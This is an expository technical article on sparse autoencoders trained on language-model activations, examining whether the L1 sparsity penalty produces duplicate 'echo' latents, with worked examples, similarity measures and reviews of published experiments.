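# Echo features in sparse autoencoders and the L1 penalty

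## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and where the L1 penalty comes in

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. At each point in a text, the language model's activations form a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has one clear meaning. The SAE rewrites this vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Each direction belongs to one hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent. Researchers hope that a latent stands for something a person could name, such as Korean text, so that they can see what the model represents and change it.

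An echo feature is a latent whose direction and meaning almost match another's, so that several latents carry one signal. A suspected cause is the L1 penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the sum of the latents' activations and is meant to keep most of them at zero. Whether it does cause echo features depends on exactly what training rewards.

### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation for hard-to-read activations is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A 500-dimensional space has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are almost perpendicular, and the network can give each feature one of those. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes others look faintly active too, which is called interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues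 (2022) trained small networks to pass five synthetic features through two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks represented more than two, since rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. The experimenters knew the true features because they had chosen the directions that generated the data. In a language model we can only suppose that such features exist, though there is suggestive evidence for them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

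### Encoder, decoder and loss

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Their design has two steps:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f + b

Here x is the activation vector. The encoder matrix E produces a score for each latent, and the ReLU replaces negative scores with zero to give the latent activations f. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one latent's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. The vectors b and c are learned offsets.

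Suppose three latents in two dimensions have offsets of zero and directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with x. For x = (4, 0), which is the first direction at strength 4, the scores are 4, −2.4 and −2.4. The two negative scores are interference. The ReLU sets them to zero, giving f = (4, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (4, 0) exactly.

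If the first feature occurs at strength 2 and the second at strength 5, their sum is x = (−1, 4), and the scores are −1, 3.8 and −2.6. The first latent outputs zero even though its feature is present, and the reconstruction has a squared error of 2.56. A one-step encoder therefore works well only when overlapping features rarely occur together.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c by gradient descent to lower the average, over many activation vectors, of

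‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty. The L1 norm sums absolute values, but a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the norm here is just the sum of the latents' activations. The coefficient λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports results for SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) of a four-layer model. As λ rose from 2 to 5 to 10, the average number of active latents fell from about 82 to 33 to 9, and the normalised squared error rose from 0.095 to 0.163 to 0.255.

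### Why the directions have unit length

The loss as written can be lowered without making the activations any sparser. In the first example, halving the activation of the first latent to 2 and doubling its direction to (2, 0) leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Repeating this drives the penalty towards zero without setting any activation to zero. *Dictionary Identification* (2009), a paper on learning dictionaries with L1, had already pointed out that joint rescaling can always lower the criterion, so a constraint on scale is necessary. Bricken and colleagues therefore hold every column of D to length 1. They first did this by resetting the lengths after each training step, but it worked slightly better to remove, before the step, the part of the gradient that would have changed the length.

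A later variant, Anthropic's 2024 recipe, lets the lengths of the directions vary and includes them in the penalty. The penalty becomes λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. An activation of 2 on a direction of length 2 adds the same penalty as an activation of 4 on a direction of length 1, so shrinking an activation and lengthening its direction to match does not lower the penalty.

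That change is relevant to echo features because, according to Anthropic, the older recipe often gave higher loss, many dead latents (ones that never fire) or many nearly identical ones when run with very many latents. Both recipes use an L1 penalty, so if the newer one produces fewer duplicates, the presence of L1 can't fully explain them. But the team also changed the initialisation and other settings at the same time and did not test every change separately, so the comparison can't show which changes mattered.

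### L0, L1 and the p-penalty

The quantity that researchers would like to keep small is L0, the number of latents active on an input. L1 adds up their activations instead. Between the two lies a family that this subject keeps coming back to, the p-penalty, which raises each activation to a power p before adding: Σ fᵢᵖ. At p = 1 it is L1. As p falls towards zero, every nonzero activation contributes something closer to 1, and the total approaches L0. With p = ½ each activation counts as its square root:

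| Measure | f = (9, 0, 0) | f = (4, 1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 1 | 3 |
| p-penalty, p = ½ | 3 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| L1 | 9 | 6 |

The first vector is sparser than the second by L0 and the p-penalty, but less sparse by L1, because L1 grows in proportion to the size of each entry and the first vector has one large entry. At p = 0.1, the p-penalty totals are about 1.25 and 3.15, already close to the number of nonzero entries in each vector.

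Gradient descent can't directly minimise L0, the number of active latents, because it relies on how the loss changes when a parameter moves slightly. If an activation falls from 4 to 3.9, the number of active latents stays the same, so the penalty has zero slope and doesn't guide training. The number changes only when an activation reaches zero, and there it jumps, so the slope is undefined. Searching over sets of latents is also impractical. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 latents from 1,000, and finding the sparsest exact code is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

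The L1 penalty has a usable slope. Suppose the input has a signal of strength s along one latent's unit direction. The loss (s − f)² + λf is smallest when the latent's activation f is s − λ/2, or exactly zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.1, a signal of 0.04 gets an activation of zero and a signal of 4 gets 3.95. The missing 0.05 is shrinkage, a side effect of the penalty. A penalty on the square of f would not produce exact zeros here, because its slope shrinks as f gets small, and the weak signal would keep an activation of about 0.036.

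The L1 penalty is also convex, so for a fixed dictionary the problem has no local minima worse than the global one. Kutyniok (2012), in *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing*, credits Chen, Donoho and Saunders with replacing the count of nonzero coefficients with the closest convex norm, L1.

### What the theory guarantees, and for which problem

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, shows when the L1 problem has the same solution as the L0 problem. The task is to find f given x = D f and a known, fixed dictionary D. The simplest guarantee uses the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. As Kutyniok states the theorem, if a code f that solves the L0 problem has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) nonzero entries, it is the only solution of both the L0 and L1 problems. At μ = 0.1, the guarantee covers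 codes with up to five active entries. The three directions in the example above have a coherence of 0.6, so it covers codes with only one.

Two identical directions have a coherence of 1, which lowers the bound to "fewer than one", so the guarantee covers nothing. A dictionary with echo features comes close to that case. *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ¹/ℓ⁰-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (2019) notes that the sparsest code never uses both copies of a duplicated column, but without the guarantee, the L1 solution may not be the sparsest one.

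The theorem may not cover even a dictionary without duplicates. Coherence can't fall below √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) for n directions in m dimensions. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs that the Qwen Team released for its own language models, includes dictionaries of about 32,000 directions in 2,048 dimensions. Their minimum possible coherence is about 0.021, so the theorem covers at most 23 active latents, however training arranges the directions, but those SAEs use 50 or 100. A stronger guarantee, based on the restricted isometry property, covers more active latents for random dictionaries, but a learned dictionary isn't random, and checking the property is intractable in general.

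The larger gap is that an SAE has to find the dictionary and the codes together, which makes the problem nonconvex. Kutyniok wrote in 2012 that almost no convergence results existed for dictionary-learning algorithms. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove that when an SAE has more latents than there are true features, many different solutions reach zero reconstruction error under their simplified loss. Some of these solutions recover no true feature at all. They also give an example with two true features and two latents in which training gets stuck. One latent fires for both features and outputs their average, the other is dead, and the gradient is zero although a perfect solution exists. Their analysis concerns reconstruction under a sparse activation rule, so it doesn't show how an added L1 term would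 affect which perfect solution training reaches. It does rule out inferring that an SAE trained with L1 recovers the true features just because L1 recovers sparse codes.

An SAE computes its feature activations with a one-step encoder rather than solving the L1 problem afresh for each input. Bricken and colleagues call this encoder an approximation to more powerful sparse-coding algorithms. They accepted the weaker method because it scales to billions of training vectors, and because a stronger one might find features that the language model itself can't access, since its layers are similar to the encoder.

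### The rules in use in 2025 and 2026

TopK, the main alternative to L1, keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on activation size. Training minimises reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term that revives dead latents, and k fixes L0 directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied TopK to language models at scale in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, arguing that L1 approximates L0 imperfectly and biases activations towards zero.

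BatchTopK applies the same idea to a whole batch. It keeps the kB largest activations across B inputs, so one input may use more latents than another. After training, a fixed threshold determines which activations are kept, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes for its own SAEs.

JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and lets it fire only above that threshold. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, combine it with a penalty on L0 itself. Because L0 has no usable gradient, they train the thresholds with an artificial gradient that acts only in a narrow band around each one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also uses JumpReLU but penalizes each latent by tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖), which rises steeply at first and levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent is penalized hardly more than a moderately active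 one.

Most of the SAEs that other researchers download now use these rules. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope use TopK, while Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen3-Instruct suite of He and colleagues use JumpReLU. L1 is now used mostly as a baseline. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) trains "Standard" L1 SAEs alongside the newer kinds on Llama-3.1-8B, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same on other models, with six values of λ from 0.012 to 0.060. L1 also still appears in working configurations. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) lists an L1 coefficient of 5.0, with the penalty scaled by decoder length, among the settings for its JumpReLU SAEs.

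## What counts as an echo feature

Two latents count as echo features if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity close to 1 and they represent the same thing. One test is to replace the pair with a single latent whose activation is the sum of the two. If the reconstruction barely changes and the replacement loses no distinction that a person could name, the latents are echo features.

Suppose a language model marks French text with a signal of strength 4 along one direction, and two SAE latents both point in that direction. If they are co-active duplicates, both fire on every French passage, for instance at strength 2 each. If they are alternating duplicates, each fires at strength 4 on a different half of the French passages. In both cases, one latent firing at strength 4 on all French text would give the same reconstruction. Real pairs can also fire together on some inputs and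 separately on others.

"Echo feature" is not a standard term and doesn't seem to come from a published paper. Researchers mostly write about redundant or duplicate latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) counts dead latents separately from "duplicated atoms", which are clusters of latents with nearly identical decoder directions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls the alternating kind "feature sharding".

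There is no standard threshold for "nearly identical" either. Zhang and Wang mainly use a cosine of 0.7, while other researchers have looked at pairs above 0.9 or 0.97. If one latent replaces another and their directions have cosine c, the reconstruction loses a share 1 − c² of the replaced latent's squared strength, which is 51% at 0.7, 19% at 0.9 and 6% at 0.97. A pair at 0.7 is therefore hardly a duplicate, though it is far more similar than chance would produce.

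### Measuring the similarity of two latents

If French makes up 2% of the inputs, the common measures give these values for the two kinds of duplicate:

| Measure | Co-active | Alternating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder cosine | 1 | 1 |
| Encoder cosine | 1 | below 1 |
| Cosine of activations | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation of activations | 1 | −0.01 |
| Co-firing rate | 1 | 0 |
| French signal left after removing one latent | 2 on every passage | 4 on half, 0 on half |

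The co-firing rate here is the number of inputs on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. The correlation is the cosine of activations after subtracting each latent's average.

Decoder cosine doesn't distinguish the two kinds, and it is also high for some pairs that aren't echoes. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that some Gemma Scope SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined further, all of those neighbours were dead across more than 250 million tokens, so no signal passed through both latents of a pair. They also trained L1 SAEs on points around a circle, and each latent fired on its own arc. With 24 evenly spaced directions, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97 although they represent different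 positions. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) points out that latents can also be close together because each mixes in other, correlated features.

The sign of the cosine also matters. Gao and colleagues often found pairs of frequently firing latents in GPT-2 small with a decoder cosine near −1. The latents in each pair write in nearly opposite directions, but a measure based on the absolute cosine, such as coherence, would count them as duplicates.

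Encoder cosine tends to miss alternating duplicates because they need different encoder directions. If two ReLU latents share an encoder direction and differ only in their offsets, they can't divide the French passages between them, since one fires on every input where the other does, and perhaps on more. Trained SAEs show a related pattern. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that latents with a close decoder neighbour tended to have encoders that differed more from their own decoders. Zhang and Wang found that redundant pairs among the latents with the largest share of total activation had an average encoder cosine of only 0.43.

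The activation measures have the opposite weakness. A search for high correlations misses alternating duplicates, because their correlation of −0.01 is about what two unrelated latents would have, but it finds latents for different things that always occur together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that decoder cosine and activation cosine don't constrain each other. Either can be 1 while the other is 0, even when the reconstruction is exact.

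The two measures often agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and reports an R² of 0.87 between the two measures for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5. But those pairs take one latent from each SAE, so a close match doesn't show that either SAE contains duplicates. Each could have a single latent for French, for example. Zhang and Wang looked at pairs with similar decoders inside the same SAE. On average, 21.5% of these pairs fired at largely separate positions, and in 15.3% one latent's firing positions lay mostly within the other's. That 15.3% would include duplicates that fire together, but also pairs in which one latent is just narrower than the other.

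Such nesting also lowers the activation cosine. If one latent fires on all French text and another fires at the same strength on half of it, their activation cosine is 0.71. To connect broad latents with narrow ones, Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine only over tokens where one latent fires, then only over tokens where the other does, and kept the larger value. This gives 1 for the French pair, but still 0 for alternating duplicates.

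Another approach is to remove a latent and see what changes. Bricken and colleagues subtract the latent's activation times its direction from the model's activations, run the rest of the model and record the change in each token's log-likelihood. This can make co-active duplicates look useless. If later layers need a French signal of only 1, removing either latent leaves a signal of 2 and changes nothing.

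Comparing the effects of removing latents also fails to identify alternating duplicates. Suvorikova and colleagues define a causal similarity that compares, input by input, how the output changes when each latent is removed. If the rest of the network is linear, this similarity equals the activation cosine times the cosine of the two decoder directions after that linear map is applied to them. For alternating duplicates the similarity is zero, because at least one of the two latents is inactive on every input, and removing an inactive latent has no effect.

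Zhang and Wang get around this by adding directions instead. In a TopK SAE on the small language model Pythia-160M, they studied one latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". The latents fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. On 18 prompts where neither was active, they added each decoder direction in turn. Both usually raised the score of the same target word, and the two sets of effects had a cosine of 0.94. This is good evidence that the latents have similar downstream effects, but they are a weak case of an echo. Their decoder cosine is 0.74, which leaves 45% of the squared strength unshared, and a person can easily name the difference.

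### Patterns that resemble echoes

Several other patterns in SAEs produce similar-looking latents.

| Pattern | Decoder direction | Encoder direction | Firing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-active duplicates | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Together |
| Alternating duplicates | Nearly the same | Different | Apart |
| Feature splitting | Similar, with meaningful differences | Similar but tilted apart | Mostly apart, on nameable subtopics |
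| Feature absorption | The specific latent includes the general direction | The general latent's encoder points away from the specific case | The general latent is silent on the specific case |
| Combination latents | A mix of several features | Responds to the features jointly | When the features occur together |
| Dead latents | Any, sometimes beside a live latent | Never gives a positive score | Never |

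Feature splitting is the hardest to distinguish from alternating duplicates. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "math" latent that may be replaced by "algebra" and "geometry" latents as an SAE grows. Unlike echoes, the narrower latents also write somewhat different things.

Bricken and colleagues found latents that at first looked like duplicates. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, and a larger SAE had three with similar decoder directions. One of the three fired mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text. The digit latent also gave further digits a much lower score as the next token, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one. Merging the three latents would lose this information, so they aren't echoes. The difference between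 a split feature and a set of echoes is still one of degree. Suvorikova and colleagues model a split as several latents that share one decoder direction and never fire together, which is exactly a set of alternating duplicates.

Absorption can meet a numerical test for duplication. Let the first coordinate represent French and the second recipes, and suppose recipes occur only in French. Plain French text is then (1, 0) and a French recipe is (1, 1). A general latent with decoder (1, 0) and encoder (1, −1) has activation 1 on the plain text and 0 on the recipe. A specific latent with encoder (0, 1) fires on the recipe instead, and its decoder, (1, 1)/√2, writes both the French and recipe parts. The two decoders have a cosine of 0.71 and the latents never fire together, so at a threshold of 0.7 they look like alternating duplicates. They aren't duplicates, because the specific latent also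 carries the recipe signal. The mismatch between the general latent's encoder and decoder is a useful clue to absorption, since *Broken Latents* reports that forcing the two to be identical removes absorption in a simple toy model.

A combination latent doesn't have to replace a general latent in this way. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argues that the L1 penalty may lead latents to represent common combinations of features instead of individual features. A latent for "French and legal" would then have a decoder direction close to both the French and legal directions without duplicating either.

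### Nanda's ultra-rare latents

In 2023 Neel Nanda replicated Bricken and colleagues' work and found a cluster of latents for which the measures give conflicting results. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an L1 SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. About 60% of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these ultra-rare latents, 97.5% had an encoder direction with a cosine above 0.95 to the group's average, and 95% fired together on one input. By encoder cosine, nearly 10,000 latents look like copies of one, but their decoder directions were scattered, with very little of the variation along any single direction.

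These latents are probably not echoes. They detect nearly the same thing but write in different directions, so one latent's direction can't replace the others. They also don't seem to carry a signal worth repeating, since Nanda couldn't interpret them and they accounted for only about one percentage point of the SAE's 92% score for preserving the language model's performance. Using several of them to carry one signal would also add more to the L1 penalty than using a single latent. Two latents firing at strength a along perpendicular unit directions add 2a, whereas one latent writing their sum adds about 1.41a.

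A commenter on the post suggested that these latents were dying. When a useless latent fires, the L1 penalty pushes its encoder to fire less. All such latents then move towards the same encoder direction, the one that keeps nearly all the data below the firing threshold, while nothing pulls their decoders together. The process slows near the end because a latent's weights change only when it fires. This would explain why a second SAE with a different random seed found nearly the same encoder direction (cosine 0.96), and why a new cluster formed around another direction when Nanda ruled out the first. Bricken and colleagues had also found an ultra-rare cluster, which they judged an artifact of training, and noticed that more of these latents died with longer training.

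Nanda found the explanation persuasive, but some details fit it poorly. The commenter expected unusually large negative offsets and didn't find them in Nanda's SAE. Dying latents should also fire less often over time, but Nanda saw their frequency rise after about 1.6 billion tokens of training. Nanda was regularly reinitialising the rarest latents, which makes that trend hard to interpret.

The scattered decoders also leave some doubt about whether the latents repeat one another. The language model's next matrix reduces the 2,048 neurons to 512 dimensions, so three quarters of the neuron space has no effect on the output. Two decoder directions could be perpendicular in neuron space and still have the same effect on the output. Comparing them after that matrix would be a fairer test.

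### How common near-duplicates are in L1-trained SAEs

No published figure seems to exist for the share of near-duplicates across a whole L1-trained SAE. The closest comes from Zhang and Wang, who evaluated more than 600 SAEs of seven kinds. In "Standard ReLU" SAEs, the design usually trained with L1, 26.1% of the ten most dominant latents and 20.5% of the top 100 belonged to a redundant pair at a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7. The top ten contained an average of 2.6 redundant latents and 4.7 redundant pairs. Three latents can form at most three pairs, so the duplicates must be concentrated in some of the SAEs.

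These percentages probably overstate the share in the full dictionary. Across all seven kinds, the most dominant quarter of latents had a median of 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. The 0.7 threshold also lets in pairs that have split or absorbed a feature.

Michaud and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with 7,680 latents on Inception-v1, an image classifier. They write that "a meaningful fraction" of the latents had a very close neighbour, but they give no number. They suggest duplication as one possible reason.

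*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) gives a count for a related design, the crosscoder. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, in which each latent has one activation and a separate decoder direction for each model. The paper compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In its L1 crosscoder, 3,176 latents wrote almost only to the chat model. There were 109 pairs in which one of these latents had a decoder cosine similarity above 0.9 with a latent that wrote almost only to the base model. A BatchTopK crosscoder had no comparable pairs.

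They scored each pair from 0 (its high activations always coincide) to 1 (they never do), and found that 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts. A pair that fires together but unequally can score as alternating, because an activation counts as high only above 70% of the pair's maximum and as low below 30%. For example, two latents that always split a signal of 4 into 3.2 and 0.8 score 1, although they always fire together. The count of 109 doesn't directly apply to ordinary SAEs, because the two latents in each pair write to different models.

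Sparse autoencoders can learn redundant latents without an L1 penalty. In a poster on denoising training, Pan, Wang and Lei report that only 85% of latents in standard TopK SAEs are unique.

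## Does L1 favour dividing one signal among similar latents?

Dividing a signal between two latents does not lower the L1 penalty, because L1 adds the activations together and two halves add up to the whole. The usual argument against L1 is that dividing the signal does lower the penalty, so training will produce co-active duplicates. This argument relies on two true premises: L1 adds more to the loss for a large activation than for a small one, and dividing a signal replaces one large activation with two small ones. However, these premises do not imply that the total penalty falls.

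Suppose French text produces a signal of strength 1, and several latents have exactly that direction. The decoder adds their outputs, so the reconstruction is the same however they divide the signal. Only the penalty can differ:

| Penalty | One latent at 1 | Two latents at ½ | Four latents at ¼ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares (p = 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| L1 (p = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square roots (p = ½) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
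| L0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With n equal shares, the total is n^(1 − p), which falls as n grows if p is above 1 and rises if p is below 1. At p = 1, the total is the same for any number of shares, even unequal ones, since 0.8 and 0.2 also add up to 1. Anthropic's later version of the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its direction. It gives the same result because each product is the strength that the latent contributes.

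So L1 neither encourages nor discourages exact co-active duplicates. It is fairer to criticise L1 for not discouraging them than to make the usual complaint that it encourages them.

### Directions that are close but not equal

If the two directions differ slightly, the pair costs slightly more than a single latent. Let d₁ and d₂ be unit directions with cosine c, at equal angles on either side of a signal of strength 1. If both latents fire at strength a, their sideways parts cancel and their sum has length a√(2 + 2c). To match the signal, a must be 1/√(2 + 2c), so the two activations add up to

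2a = √(2/(1 + c))

At c = 0.9 the total activation is 1.026, which is 2.6% more than with one latent that points along the signal. The excess is 0.8% at c = 0.97 and 8.5% at c = 0.7. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) prove more generally that, for unit directions and non-negative activations, the activations always add up to at least the length of the reconstruction, with equality only if every active latent points exactly along it.

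The extra L1 penalty for splitting a signal between two different directions favours bringing those directions together, but this can still leave two latents. Suppose, as a simple case, that both respond only to French. While their directions differ, switching one latent off leaves an error perpendicular to the other's direction, which at c = 0.9 is 5% of the squared signal, so both stay on. Shrinkage makes the reconstruction slightly too short, leaving an error along the French direction, and gradient descent turns both decoder directions towards it. As they converge, the extra penalty disappears, and the result is a pair of exact duplicates, which L1 penalises no more than a single latent.

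### A test with one dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's experiments come closest to testing the extra L1 penalty directly, although the latents they studied are not echo features. Language models often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These can make almost all the variance lie along one direction. In the middle layer of GPT-2, that direction accounts for 97% of the variance.

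A TopK SAE can reconstruct such a direction equally well in many ways, because TopK limits how many latents fire but not how strongly. One latent can point along the direction, or many can point partly along it while their perpendicular components cancel. Delisle and Tan found that TopK SAEs usually learn the second arrangement, with a different set of latents in each training run. They then added an L1 term, with coefficient β, to TopK SAEs that had 3,072 latents and kept 64 active. They trained five SAEs at each value of β, changing only the initial weights.

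Their main measure was reproducibility. They picked the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the language model's predictions, and counted how many had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in another run. They also counted latents by their squared cosine with the dominant direction:

| β | Top 50 with a match in another run | Latents with squared cosine 0.01 to 0.3 | Latents with squared cosine above 0.3 | L0 |
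| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.4% | 65 | 1.8 | 64.0 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 97 | 2.4 | 64.0 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 461 | 5.0 | 63.8 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 1,307 | 9.8 | 63.5 |

The L1 term made the important latents far more reproducible, with almost no loss of sparsity. The reconstruction error outside the dominant direction fell slightly, from 0.1394 to 0.1387 of the variance there. L1 scattered the signal across more latents rather than gathering it into one. The number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction (middle columns) grew twentyfold, to more than 40% of the dictionary.

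A likely explanation is that one latent writing a sum adds less to the penalty than two latents writing its perpendicular parts, as with Nanda's ultra-rare latents. For an input with strength 5 along the dominant direction and 12 along some topic's direction, the penalty is 13 with one latent and 17 with two. Many topic latents would then tilt slightly towards the dominant direction. The latents' sideways parts fit this explanation, since their average cosine between matched latents from different runs rose from 0.165 without L1 to 0.831 at β = 0.3. With L1, these parts no longer seem arbitrary and instead seem to reflect something in the data that is shared across runs.

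These latents don't duplicate one another. A squared cosine of 0.3 is a cosine of 0.55, so most of each latent's direction is its own. If latents with a cosine between 0.1 and 0.55 to the dominant direction rebuilt it by cancelling their perpendicular components, their activations would add up to between 1.8 and 10 times its strength. L1 strongly discourages this, whereas splitting a signal between two French latents with a cosine of 0.9 increases the penalty by only 2.6%.

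The reproducibility score also can't rule out duplicates. Several latents in one run may match the same latent in another, so if every run learned two latents for French, both would count as reproducible. The same caution applies to Delisle and Tan's comparison of whole designs. In SAEs trained with a ReLU and L1 alone, between 95% and 100% of the top 50 latents had a match in each of eight language models, compared with 5.5% to 90% for TopK. This is good evidence that L1 makes solutions more repeatable, but we can infer little from it about how many copies each solution contains.

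### Shrinkage doesn't pay for a second latent

A subtler argument against L1 relies on shrinkage. If L1 leaves part of every signal unreconstructed, a second latent might lower the total loss by supplying the missing part.

As before, a latent's best activation for a signal of strength g is g − λ/2, so an amount λ/2 of the signal is missing. Now let a second latent with the same direction fire at strength b. The loss changes by

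(λ/2 − b)² − (λ/2)² + λb = b²

For very small b, each unit of b lowers the reconstruction error by just under λ and raises the penalty by exactly λ, so any activation of the second latent makes the loss slightly worse. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0.01, the error falls by 0.0009 and the penalty rises by 0.001. If the second latent's direction has a cosine of c with the signal, the error falls by only about cλ per unit, so the loss rises more.

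In practice, a latent may miss the signal by more than λ/2, for instance because its encoder estimates the signal poorly. Adding a second latent then lowers the loss. If 0.5 of the signal is missing and λ is 0.1, a second latent firing at 0.45 cuts the loss from 0.25 to 0.0475. But this reduction comes from the reconstruction error, and it would be larger without L1, because the second latent could then supply the full 0.5 and cut the loss to zero.

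Shrinkage itself can be substantial. One set of L1 SAEs, with 2,048 latents each, was trained on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions averaged only 84% to 89% of the length of the original activations. The loss divided the squared error by the number of dimensions, which raises the predicted shortfall in each latent from λ/2 to 512λ/2, or about 0.51 at the λ of 0.002 used for these SAEs.

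Continued training without the penalty can recover part of this. The encoders stayed frozen, so the same latents fired on the same inputs. Retraining the decoders and a scale factor for each latent raised the average length to between 92% and 98% in those five layers. The squared error fell by about 9%. Inserting an SAE's reconstructions into the language model makes it predict text worse, which increases its perplexity, and the retraining removed about 24% of that increase.

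The corrections only partly fit the formula, which predicts that every latent falls short by the same amount, however strongly or often it fires. The correction a latent received had almost no correlation with the log of its strength (−0.08), although this rose to 0.38 with frequency held fixed. Its correlation with the log of how often the latent fired was 0.57. Something besides the simple λ/2 effect probably affected the latents that fire often.

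None of this shows whether those SAEs had duplicates. When two exact duplicates are both active, with activations a and b, the loss is (g − a − b)² + λ(a + b), which depends only on a + b. At the minimum, this sum falls short of g by λ/2, as a single latent's activation would.

### What decides between one latent and two

L1 doesn't determine how the signal is divided, so other details of training must, including the starting weights. If two latents have the same decoder direction, their encoders receive identical updates on every input where both fire, because each update depends only on the input, the reconstruction error and that direction. The difference between the two encoders therefore stays as it was at the start, as does the difference between their activations on a given input.

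Delisle and Tan show that starting weights can change how many latents share a direction. In ten TopK SAEs for GPT-2, with no L1 term, they set one decoder direction along the dominant direction before training and left it free to move. The median number of latents sharing the dominant direction fell from 65 to one, though the error outside that direction rose from 0.149 to 0.165. Doubling the dictionary size with ordinary starting weights gave a median of 64, so spare latents alone didn't produce more sharing.

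Gradient noise, the randomness that comes from training on small batches, can change the shares only through inputs that affect the two latents differently, such as those where only one fires. It favours neither latent, but it may reduce the number of duplicates, because a latent that no longer fires on any input gets no updates from the loss. If random drift takes one latent's share to zero, the share stays there unless the training recipe revives dead latents. No one seems to have measured how often this happens to duplicates.

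Even when the encoder is imperfect, two latents that always fire together detect nothing that a single latent couldn't. If their encoder directions are e₁ and e₂ and their offsets are c₁ and c₂, their activations on an input x add up to (e₁ + e₂)·x + c₁ + c₂. A single latent with the summed weights gives the same total. The second encoder helps only on inputs where just one of the two latents fires, which makes the pair at least partly alternating.

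Unlike L1, weight decay favours sharing. Some training recipes add it as a separate penalty on the sum of the squared weights, to keep them small. If one latent has encoder vector w, two latents can produce the same total activation with w/2 each. Their squared lengths add up to 2 × ‖w‖²/4, which is half of ‖w‖². With ten equal shares, the total is a tenth of ‖w‖². Even a small amount of weight decay would therefore break the tie under L1 in favour of equal co-active duplicates, and L1 would not be their cause. Delisle and Tan don't list weight decay among their settings, but anyone who looks for duplicates in an SAE should check for it.

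### The lasso and the elastic net

The same problem arises in the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. For a fixed dictionary, finding the best L1 code for one input is a lasso problem in which the latents' directions are the predictors and their activations are the coefficients. If two predictors are identical, the lasso has infinitely many solutions, one for every way of dividing the total coefficient between them.

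If the predictors are similar but not identical, the lasso often uses only one. Suppose two latents have a cosine of 0.9, λ is 0.1, and the input is a signal of strength 4 along the first latent's direction. The first latent takes an activation of 3.95, which leaves 0.05 of the signal unreconstructed. Activating the second latent to recover some of it would reduce the squared error by only 0.09 per unit of activation while adding 0.1 to the penalty, so the second latent stays at zero.

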